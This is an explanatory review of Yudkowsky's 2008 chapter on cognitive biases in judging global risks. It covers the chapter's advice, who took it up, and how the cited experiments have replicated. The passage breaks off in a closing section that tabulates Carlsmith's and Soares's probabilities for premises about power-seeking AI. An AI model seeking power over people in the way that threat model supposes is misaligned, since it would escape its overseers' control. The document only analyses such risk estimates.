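# Yudkowsky's 2008 Chapter on Cognitive Biases and Global Risks as Advice for Risk Researchers

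## The 2008 chapter, its advice and who took it up

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* is a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher. It is on pages 91 to 119 of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in July 2008. Much of the book deals with particular dangers, such as supervolcanoes and asteroids, but Yudkowsky writes about the people who estimate those dangers. He summarises several decades of psychological experiments on errors of judgement and advises anyone who studies existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential) to learn about these errors and look for them first in their own thinking.

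The experiments come mostly from the heuristics and biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. Its central idea is that people judge quantities and probabilities with mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which are quick and usually good enough but lead to regular patterns of error, or biases. Yudkowsky applies this research on human error to extinction because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if it happens, it will probably happen by mistake.

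Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The chapter circulated on mailing lists long before it was printed. By 3 May 2006 he had posted the section on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone, to a list called SL4. Loosemore (2006) immediately objected, in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, that people in ordinary conversation hear "A" as "A and not B", so they are answering a different question from the one the experimenter has in mind. Yudkowsky (2006) called this an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" and was still arguing about it on 25 August. On 4 June, in *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) had sent the whole chapter to eight addresses, most of them discussion lists, and asked readers to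 point out any gross mistakes. The draft of 31 August, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), answers Loosemore's objection and is otherwise close to the printed version.

Some early readers valued the chapter more as a general primer than as a work about extinction. In *Heuristics and Biases* (2007), a blogger who was a friend of Yudkowsky's called it the best discussion of the subject they had read and urged readers to print it out.

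### The expert on Substance P

Yudkowsky opens with an invented case in which a strong enough radio signal would set off Substance P, an explosive powerful enough to wreck the planet. You ask the world's leading expert, who has worked with Substance P for thirty years, how strong the signal must be. The expert says the threshold is probably around 4,000 terawatts. You then ask for a 98% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 98 times out of 100. The expert is 99% sure that the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure that it is below 80,000. When you ask whether 10 terawatts could set off the explosive, the expert says that is impossible.

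This does not look careless. According to Yudkowsky, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which many regard as the first major probabilistic risk assessment, used the same method.

Asking for the best guess first creates a problem because of anchoring, the influence that a number one has just considered, even an irrelevant one, has on a later estimate. Having said 4,000, the expert finds a lower bound by moving down from there until the figures begin to sound improbable, and finds an upper bound by moving up in the same way. People who adjust from a starting point tend to stop too soon, so both bounds end up too close to the guess. They reflect partly what the expert knows about Substance P and partly where the search began. Asking for the bounds before the best guess would at least remove that anchor.

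It would not make the bounds trustworthy. Yudkowsky says the method contains at least two major mistakes but explains only the anchoring. The other is presumably the confidence itself, which gets a long section later. People are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of their answers that turn out right, and overconfident when they are right less often than their stated confidence implies. When experimenters ask for 98% intervals, the truth falls outside them far more than 2% of the time, and specialists have done badly at similar tasks.

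For Substance P, safety depends on the lower bound. Taken at face value, the expert's estimate allows a 1% chance that a signal under 500 terawatts would destroy the world, which is already a serious risk. If experts who claim to be 99% sure are really wrong one time in ten, the chance is 10%, and nobody should take much comfort from hearing that disaster at 10 terawatts is "impossible".

Yudkowsky makes an exception for calculations that rest on actuarial data or on a precise, well-confirmed model. Lottery companies, for example, would go broke if combinatorics could not deliver odds of one in a hundred million. But when an expert says "a million to one" without such data or such a model, he would read it as more like 20 to 1, though he admits the conversion is not exact.

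### The biases and what Yudkowsky infers from them

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people may tend to underestimate the risk of one. Living through small disasters doesn't seem to help either. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where people treated the worst flood in recent experience as roughly the worst they had to worry about. After dams and levees made floods rarer, people took fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage went up.

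Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. It makes past catastrophes look easier to prevent than they were. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. There had been warning signs about the seals, but to prevent the accident without hindsight, engineers would have had to follow up every warning that looked equally serious at the time. Hindsight also leads people to draw lessons that are too narrow. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American authorities banned box-cutters from aeroplanes, when the wider lesson was to prepare for things nobody expects.

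Yudkowsky borrows the term "Black Swans" from the essayist Nassim Taleb for events so rare and so large that they can outweigh all the ordinary events on record. His example is an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It seems reliably profitable but loses $10.20 on average.

The conjunction fallacy violates one of the simplest rules of probability, p(A and B) ≤ p(A). Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, though it often makes it more convincing. In a related error, people overestimate the chance that many likely things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. Suppose someone argues that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, where the failure of any one would be fatal. If each is 90% likely to hold and they are independent, all five hold only 59% of the time.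 Similarly, if there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is 52%. Yudkowsky points out that extinction is a disjunctive event, meaning that any one of several things could bring it about, and people tend to underestimate the probability of such events.

Other biases concern feeling. The affect heuristic is judging both the risks and the benefits of something from one overall good or bad feeling about it, so good news about its benefits also makes its risks seem smaller. Yudkowsky uses himself as an example. He once expected the most benefit from artificial intelligence, less from nanotechnology and the least from biotechnology, and he worried about them in the opposite order, with no worry at all about artificial intelligence. After years of closer work, he ranked the benefits much the same but had reversed his ranking of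 the worries. Scope neglect is valuing a problem almost the same whatever its size. People do not become ten times as determined to stop a risk when its death toll rises from ten million to a hundred million.

The chapter also describes two biases in how people treat evidence. Confirmation bias is looking for support for what one already believes, and disconfirmation bias, or motivated scepticism, is scrutinising unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. If a paper concludes that some catastrophe is impossible, its readers have to trust that the authors did not look a little harder for mistakes in equations that pointed to the conclusion they didn't want. Yudkowsky also warns that if the mere suggestion of an existential risk were enough to shut a project down, scientists would stop making such suggestions, and he says he doesn't know how to solve this.

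The last bias on Yudkowsky's list is the bystander effect, from social psychology. People are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present, partly because each person looks to the others for a sign that something is wrong and sees that they appear calm. Yudkowsky suspects that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about extinction are also looking to others for a sign of danger.

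### The advice

Yudkowsky's most important rule is to inspect your own arguments as hard as your opponents'. Someone who learns a list of biases and applies it only to other people becomes less likely to change their mind. For this reason, Yudkowsky avoids bringing up the research on overconfidence until people have heard about confirmation bias, and the chapter covers the two in that order. He does the same in lectures, as he explained in a blog post, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*.

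Yudkowsky's second rule is to refute factual errors before diagnosing psychology. If there are no factual errors, he sees no reason why the psychology should matter. A critic may find a novel about an asteroid strike naive and gloomy, but estimating the annual probability of a strike requires astronomy, not literary criticism. He thinks that talk of biases is harder to abuse than psychoanalysis, since anyone who alleges a conjunction fallacy has to say which details are doubtful.

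Yudkowsky doesn't quite keep to this rule himself. When he reads an expert's "million to one" as 20 to 1, he discounts for the expert's psychology without having found a factual error. The discount seems defensible because it applies equally to every unsupported estimate, including one's own. But it means the rule no longer applies where there are few facts to check, as in much of the study of extinction.

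Yudkowsky advises risk researchers to count every added detail against a forecast. He admits that he once gave a 90% chance of artificial intelligence arriving between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and writes that this statement now seems to him "complete gibberish". The advice also applies to precautions. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the defence would cover more cases.

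Yudkowsky made the same point about details in a 2007 blog post, *Burdensome Details*, and some readers objected. One commented that futurists mostly offer a detailed scenario to mean "something like this", much as *Frankenstein* conveys a general worry about reckless experiments. Another, Nick Tarleton, noted that a detail can be informative. A forecaster who had never thought of a Soviet invasion of Poland might reasonably think a break in US-Soviet relations more likely once somebody mentioned the invasion. Both comments seem right, and they limit the rule. A detailed story should not be rated more probable than its own outline, but that is no reason to stop writing detailed stories to find out what could go wrong.

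Yudkowsky also advises against reasoning from fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a mention of *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People who mention these stories know they didn't happen, but the stories still come to mind as if they were historical cases and set the terms of the discussion. The error therefore combines availability and anchoring. Storytellers also have to include concrete details, each of which would make a forecast less likely to come true.

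Finally, Yudkowsky wants the same person to have expertise in the subject and knowledge of biases. A committee on a possible physics disaster needs physicists, but it also needs someone who remembers that Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction was "Nuts!", or that the Castle Bravo bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight because its designers had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. He thinks sending a physicist and a psychologist would not be enough, because a scholar of biases who cannot read the equations could hardly check the work of physicists who know nothing about biases.

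All of this rests on Yudkowsky's inference that people make the same errors about the end of the world as they do in the studies he cites, which are about things like floods, insurance and drowning birds. He acknowledges near the end that "there is not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks", and adds that there should be. His one observation about extinction in particular, which he labels as anecdotal, is that the subject seems to switch people into a different mode of thinking, so that someone who would never hurt a child will remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

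### Who took it up

Yudkowsky was the first to popularise the chapter. In 2007 he put the draft on his website under a licence that let anyone copy it, and he reworked much of it into blog posts that appeared before the book did. *Scope Insensitivity* reuses the chapter's examples almost unchanged. *Making History Available*, from 31 August, adds a remedy for the availability heuristic, which is to read history as though you had lived through it yourself, remembering a thousand peasants' lives for every ruler's. A person who "remembers" Rome falling should find it easier to believe that the modern world could fall too. The exercise is appealing, but Yudkowsky offers no test of it.

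The book was on sale in time for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008), which brought specialists to Oxford from 17 to 20 July. Yudkowsky spoke there on "Rationally Considering the End of the World". In the abstract on the institute's site, he suggests that humanity's greatest need when facing such risks may simply be to stay in a scientific and engineering frame of mind.

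Yudkowsky presented the material to a larger audience at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009, a conference on the future of technology organised by the Singularity Institute. Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, put the attendance at over 800. The talk was called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine about technology and society, reported that he covered the conjunction fallacy, scope insensitivity, availability, the difficulty of imagining future technology, and conformity. According to the magazine, he ended by asking why the nation spends millions on football and so little on threats to its existence, and answered that we are crazy, to which its reporter immediately objected.

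That account makes the talk sound like an accusation against the public, and it doesn't mention the chapter's main instruction, to watch yourself above all. The talk was short and the report was hostile, so Yudkowsky may have given the instruction and the report left it out. Another attendee, writing for the Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, called the talk Yudkowsky's "usual thing" and argued that if humans decide this badly, the world should develop AI as fast as possible and let it do better, a conclusion Yudkowsky is unlikely to have wanted.

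People who wrote for researchers kept closer to the original. Harack, in *Know yourself*, addressed students of existential risk and repeated the central rule as "Criticize yourself most of all", adding that knowledge is not enough without practice and outside feedback. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can, cut the chapter from about 13,500 words to about 1,500 so that more existential-risk researchers would know its contents. For confirmation bias, the contributor recommends awareness as the cure but omits disconfirmation bias, which was Yudkowsky's reason for calling that kind of awareness dangerous.

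In 2018 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases for a long paper on AI research and human survival. Psychologists had by then failed to replicate many well-known experiments, so Critch chose biases that had held up and were relevant to AI. They were the illusion of control, scope insensitivity, escalation of commitment (pressing on with a failing plan), the mere-exposure effect (growing fond of whatever one sees often) and optimism bias (thinking oneself less at risk than one's peers). The mere-exposure effect might lead developers who have spent months with a system to feel that it is safe just because it is familiar. Of the five, only scope insensitivity has a section in Yudkowsky's chapter.

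The paper does not include the list. A prospective co-author asked Critch to remove it, fearing that academic AI researchers would not know the cognitive science, and then left the project anyway. Critch published the list some years later, after a public statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023 had made the subject more respectable.

The chapter was still in use in 2025, when Davies and Roy-Stang published *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* in the journal *AI and Ethics*. They set out to extend Yudkowsky's work to AI developers, policymakers and the general public, with a longer list of biases and remedies for each. They add rules for organisations to his rules for individuals. For example, a company might require its teams to write down many possible risks before choosing which safety mechanisms to build, so that they don't just work on the first danger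 that came to mind. They also drop biases for which they found the evidence less convincing, and propose experiments to test whether people show the remaining ones when thinking about advanced AI.

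## The experiments behind the advice and how they have held up

Davies and Roy-Stang dropped the biases for which they found the evidence thin. In 2008 Yudkowsky had asked readers to put more trust in the experiments. He writes that anyone who suspects an experiment was badly designed should know that the obvious manipulations "have already been tried" and that the results survived. He had given similar advice in a 2007 blog post. *[SEQ RERUN] Conjunction Controversy (Or, How They Nail It Down)* summarises it as saying that scientists are generally pretty smart, so anyone who sees another possible explanation for a famous experiment should ask how they ruled it out. A reader there objected that whole fields have gone astray because everyone assumed this had been done and nobody checked. Yudkowsky and this reader each turn out to be right about some of the experiments.

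### Linda the bank teller

Of the findings Yudkowsky relies on, the conjunction fallacy most deserves his trust. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 88 undergraduates as 31, single, outspoken, very bright, a philosophy graduate and deeply concerned with social justice. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability, and 89% judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

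Loosemore thought the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". He wrote in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) that anyone who wanted to ask the strictly logical question would add that the bank teller might or might not be a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman had already tested this in 1983 by giving each person a list with only one of the two statements on it. Someone who never sees "feminist bank teller" has no reason to think "bank teller" implies "not a feminist". People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, with a mean rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller (1 being the most probable). Collins (2019) reproduces Yudkowsky's account of the experiment in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*.

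Tversky and Kahneman also described a patient with a blood clot in the lung to physicians and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% of the physicians who saw both options ranked a rare symptom together with a common one above the rare symptom alone. When asked, 60 of 62 physicians said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one. With a $10 bet on the Linda question, 56% of 60 people still made the error, compared with 89% originally. Confusion about the word "probable" may therefore explain some of the original errors, but clearly not all of them.

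Another bet doesn't use the word "and". A die has four green faces and two red ones, and you win $25 if the sequence you choose turns up somewhere in 20 rolls. The choices are RGRRR, GRGRRR and GRRRRR. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% chose GRGRRR. But RGRRR is the last five letters of GRGRRR, so it wins whenever GRGRRR does and sometimes when GRGRRR doesn't.

Loosemore tried this problem himself and also picked GRGRRR. He explained that he had been rushing, had noticed the proportions of greens and reds, and had missed that one sequence was shorter. Yudkowsky replied that this was the standard result, and that the standard explanation is that people judge how much each sequence resembles the die and answer with that instead of its probability. Loosemore also objected more broadly that such shortcuts may belong to a powerful and sensible way of thinking. Yudkowsky largely agreed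 that they are often useful, and said psychologists discover the shortcuts through the errors they cause.

Loosemore had a stronger case on questions about events. One group of students estimated the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and another group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. The earthquake group gave higher figures. Loosemore suggested that the other group had not thought of earthquakes, much as Tarleton later argued about the invasion of Poland. At least one group must still be wrong, but the mistake could be overlooking a cause, which a more detailed story would correct. These questions are also much closer to real forecasts than the Linda problem is.

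The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a different criticism. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory, because the theory may not apply to single cases such as whether Linda is a bank teller. He also argued that the errors can vanish or even reverse when people are asked about frequencies instead.

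In 2001 his colleague Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig suspected that people read that phrase as covering everyone in either group, as "doctors and nurses" does, so they also tried the clumsier "bank tellers and are feminists". He expected this wording to remove the effect, while Kahneman expected it to make no difference. They repeated the exercise with James, a rebellious dropout from a Bohemian family, who might be a Republican, or a Republican and an artist.

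In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,032 people online. Different people answered each version, and the table gives their average answers out of 100. The fallacy appears wherever the average is higher for the combined group than for the single group.

| Sketch and experiment | Bank tellers / Republicans alone | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
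|---|---|---|---|
| Linda, 2001, experiment 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Linda, 2001, experiment 2 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Linda, 2001, experiment 3 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Linda, 2021 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| James, 2001, experiment 1 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| James, 2001, experiment 2 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| James, 2001, experiment 3 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| James, 2021 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

Experiment 2 supported Hertwig, but in the 2021 study the wording made no difference, and the Linda effect appeared with both phrases. So asking about frequencies does not eliminate the fallacy. The James effect, however, disappeared. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James was a weaker stereotype, since people thought 58 of 100 people like Linda would be feminists but only 36 of 100 people like James would be artists. The fallacy is real, but it seems to need a detail that fits the description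 very well, and 89% is a poor guide to how often people get conjunctions wrong in general.

### Letters and causes of death

The chapter's section on availability opens with the question of whether R is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people this about K, L, N, R and V, all of which are more common in third place. Of the 152, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. Their explanation was that words beginning with R come to mind more easily than words with R in third place, such as "park".

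Researchers had hardly tried the obvious manipulations of the letter-frequency experiment. In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) could find only one published replication in 25 years, a one-page article. They also repeated an earlier complaint about the choice of letters. Twelve of the twenty consonants are more common in first place than in third, so someone who knew only that could sensibly guess "first" for all five letters tested, even though all five are more common in third.

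They ran three studies with German speakers, using 13 letters and comparing first place with second. To measure availability directly, they had a separate group write down as many words as they could in ten seconds. For every letter, the typical person produced at least as many words with the letter in first place as in second. If people judged by what came to mind, they should have leaned towards first place throughout, and they didn't. Their answers followed the real frequencies, only squeezed towards the middle, roughly as this formula predicts:

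estimate = actual − 0.7 × (actual − 50%)

When R is in first or second place in German, it is in first place about 20% of the time, so the formula predicts an estimate of 41%. That is too high, but correctly below 50%.

Ebersole and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test with the original English letters, on 3,088 people at about twenty sites and online. Of these, 1,612 (52%) judged most of the letters to be more common in first place, compared with 69% in 1973. For R alone, there was no reliable difference between the two places. When the same people estimated ratios, they leaned more clearly towards first place, with an effect of about half a standard deviation. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the study as a success in its entry on *Availability*, but quotes only the ratio result. It omits the nearly even split on the simple choice, which is the version Yudkowsky gives his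 readers.

The research on causes of death matters more for risk. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people greatly overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Participants thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. A follow-up study found that these errors correlated with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers, at 0.85 and 0.89.

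The squeezing formula predicts that people will overestimate rare things and underestimate common ones, even if they don't judge by recalling examples such as murders they have read about. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested four possible mechanisms on questions about which of two risks kills more people. Recalling examples and keeping a squeezed tally fitted the answers best, and about equally well. The newspaper correlations suggest that coverage matters, but coverage could also distort a tally. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's inference about extinction, which depends on recall being the mechanism.

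Another version of the heuristic, in which people judge by how easy remembering feels, has held up less well. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, journals' tendency to publish successes and leave out failures, could account for all 200 significant results in a meta-analysis of this effect. The only registered replication did not provide good support either. The effect therefore lacks good evidence, but it has not been disproved.

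### Knowing how it turned out

For hindsight bias, the chapter describes an experiment about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Five groups of students read the same background and estimated the probability of four outcomes. Four of the groups were also told which outcome had supposedly occurred, a different one for each group. Each of these four gave its own outcome a higher probability than any other group did. Yudkowsky credits the experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, but it comes from a paper that Baruch Fischhoff published alone in the same year. The dissertation *I knew it all along* attributes it correctly.

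FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* records a successful replication by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records the same team's replication of a related experiment, in which people learn the result of a scientific study and judge how likely it is to come out the same way again. That replication had 608 people and found an effect of 0.40.

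By contrast, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT lists two failures, but their descriptions are so alike that both may refer to this study. One clear success and one clear failure would be more worrying without the other research on the bias. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found it in many settings and that warning people about it has little effect.

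The most practical finding of the drawbridge experiment that Yudkowsky cites is also that warning people about a bias did little to reduce it. In 1995 Kamin and Rachlinski described a city that had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, which could block the river and cause a flood. The city counted as negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of the people who didn't know the outcome thought precautions were necessary. Among those who knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, and the figure was 56% among those who were also explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias.

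Some shifts of this kind are rational. Suppose you think the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, and then there is a flood that year. You should now think 20% is four times as likely as 5%. But the legal question is what the city could have foreseen with the information it had, and the people who heard about the flood evidently couldn't disregard it.

### Good feelings and drowning birds

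Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested the affect heuristic by giving people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Different groups read that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. Although the information about one implied nothing about the other, whatever raised people's judgement of one lowered their judgement of the other, and vice versa. Time pressure strengthened the link between low perceived risk and high perceived benefit, as you would expect if people were relying on a general feeling.

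When Emir Efendić and colleagues later repeated the experiment with many more people, they found the link again, though telling people that the benefits were low did not make them see more risk. Yudkowsky also cites a study of financial analysts, who thought that high returns went with low risk for unfamiliar stocks but with high risk for stocks they knew well. Only the second belief is consistent with economic theory. The heuristic may therefore mislead people who are new to a technology more than people who have studied it for years.

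The chapter illustrates scope neglect with a study in which three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted, oil-soaked bird and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel.

Economists have disagreed about surveys like this because courts and governments use them to put a price on environmental damage, notably after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Critics said that answers so insensitive to quantity could not measure value. Defenders such as Richard Carson replied that most carefully designed surveys do find people willing to pay more for more. The chapter includes one of Carson's own studies, in which he and Robert Mitchell multiplied the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by 600. People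 offered four times as much, $15.23 instead of $3.78, or about 65% more for every tenfold increase in risk. Their offers rose with the risk, though far less than proportionally.

The dispute also affects what we can infer from the bird survey about attitudes to extinction. Some researchers think that people answering such surveys name whatever sum they set aside for "the environment", or pay for the satisfaction of having given something. If so, the similar sums offered may reflect how people answer questions about donations more than how much they care whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die.

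### Overconfidence and "20 to 1"

Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to questions such as how many eggs the United States produces. Of 1,000 true values, 426 fell outside the ranges, when about 20 should have. Stronger wording hardly helped. People asked for 99.9% ranges missed 40% of the time, and those asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values missed 38% of the time.

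Gigerenzer counted overconfidence among the errors that changing the question can remove. The complaint about the letters might apply here too, since a quiz full of surprising answers will make almost anyone look overconfident. Some of the questions about causes of death do seem to have surprising answers (suicide is more common than homicide, for example). But it is hard to see how an unlucky choice of questions could raise the miss rate from 0.1% to 40%.

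The evidence about experts is more mixed than it looks. Seven eminent engineers each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and all seven ranges missed. But they were all predicting the same embankment, so one surprising patch of clay could have made all of them wrong. Physicians did badly over many more cases. They assessed 1,531 patients with a cough, and gave those they considered most likely to have pneumonia an average probability of 88%, but fewer than 20% of that group had it. Doctors may, however, have some reason to err on the side of suspecting pneumonia.

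Another experiment supports Yudkowsky's advice about "a million to one" most closely. In it, people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right.

| Odds people gave | Accuracy those odds imply | Actual accuracy | Odds that would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% | 6.7 to 1 |
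| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 99.9999% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

The data give odds of 9 to 1, as does the passage Yudkowsky quotes, but he uses 20 to 1 without explaining where that number comes from. The difference isn't trivial, because 9 to 1 means being wrong 10% of the time and 20 to 1 means a little under 5%. Neither figure transfers easily to an expert on a possible catastrophe. The people in the experiment were choosing between two answers and would have been right half the time by guessing, while an expert on Substance P is estimating the chance of something that may never have happened. The experiment gives good reason to distrust enormous odds, but it doesn't show what odds should replace them.

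### Soup cans and smoke

One of the chapter's examples of anchoring has held up poorly for a different reason. Yudkowsky reports that a "Limit 12 per customer" sign makes supermarket shoppers buy more cans of soup, citing a 1998 study led by Brian Wansink. In 2018 Wansink's employer, Cornell University, found that he had committed research misconduct. That doesn't prove the soup study wrong, but readers can no longer rely on it without independent confirmation.

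Anchoring has support beyond Wansink's soup study. In the classic experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at 15 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and their median answers were 25 and 45. But the soup study is Yudkowsky's only citation for the claim that anchoring is about as strong in real situations as in the laboratory, and that claim is important for anyone advising people who make real estimates.

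The bystander experiments come from social psychology, the field most affected by the replication crisis. In the best-known experiment, smoke came into a room from under a door. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but groups of three only 38% of the time. If the three had acted independently, at least one should have reported it 98% of the time.

People in real emergencies can behave quite differently. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. The two results may be compatible, because a fight is easier to recognize as an emergency than smoke under a door, and people who are unsure what they are seeing have more reason to check how others react.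 Yudkowsky's comparison with extinction depends on the threat being ambiguous, as the smoke was.

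## Whether these biases lower or raise estimates of extinction risk

Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. But a study of causes of death that he cites in the same section found that people overestimate rare, newsworthy causes such as homicide. Extinction would also be extremely rare and newsworthy, so people could overestimate its risk for the same reason.

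The direction of the error depends partly on which examples come to mind. Many people have seen films in which humanity nearly goes extinct, and Yudkowsky thinks people recall films as if they were history. Such films could raise estimates of extinction risk. But he also points out that the world is saved in them, so they might instead lower estimates by making extinction seem like something that always gets prevented at the last minute.

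If people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, as they did with the letters, then the direction of the error depends on the true probability. An estimate of 5% is too high if the real chance of extinction is one in a million and too low if it is 30%. Psychologists could show that people overestimate homicides because they had actual counts to compare with the estimates. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so knowing about the bias doesn't tell you which way to correct. Overconfidence has the same problem. Yudkowsky uses it against experts who put a disaster at a million to one, but it applies equally to someone who is 99% sure that the disaster will happen.

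### False alarms

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people are too afraid. He also cites the availability heuristic. News organisations report wars and murders but seldom report slow improvement, so people who judge by examples think the world is getting worse. In his chapter on existential threats, he adds that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a "missile gap" that didn't exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

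A scholar of existential risk went through part of Pinker's chapter almost sentence by sentence and objected to most of it. The scholar argued that many people who worry about extinction are enthusiastic about technology, so Pinker's contrast between optimists and pessimists doesn't describe them. Pinker also doesn't make clear, according to the scholar, whether he wants specialists or the general public to think less about these dangers. The scholar added that violence can decline while new technologies make a global disaster more likely.

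The point about violence seems the strongest. A falling murder rate is good evidence about murder but very weak evidence about engineered viruses. Pinker is right that exaggerated fears do harm, which people who say "better safe than sorry" tend to forget. But in both of his examples, governments overestimated an enemy's weapons, which doesn't show that anybody overestimates the chance of extinction.

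### Seven steps and seven dangers

Suppose a disaster can happen only if seven independent things all occur, each with a probability of 90%. The chance of the disaster is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

For Yudkowsky's seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

0.9⁷ appears in both calculations because escaping seven dangers also requires seven things to go right. More generally, one thing going right is enough to prevent a catastrophe that requires everything to go wrong, while everything must go right to prevent a catastrophe that any single failure could cause.

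Both results depend heavily on the dangers, or the steps, being independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each danger has a 1% chance of striking a careful world and a 19% chance of striking a careless one. Each danger's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one strikes drops from 52% to 42%. Similarly, if each step in the chain has a 99% chance of succeeding in one kind of world and an 81% chance in the other, the chance that all seven succeed rises from 48% to 58%.

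Yudkowsky is right that extinction as a whole is disjunctive, since any one of several causes would be enough. But each cause may still need a chain of events. For an engineered virus to kill everyone, somebody has to make it, it has to get out, and it has to reach people on remote islands. People tend to overestimate the probability of such a chain when it is told as a story, but if they break it into steps and give each a moderate probability, the result is very low, whether or not the chain is really that unlikely.

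### Six premises about AI

The dispute over AI shows how much this can matter. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks the danger into six premises about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and persuasion, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would let them do. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave his own off-the-cuff probabilities for these premises, each assuming that the earlier ones are true.

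| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
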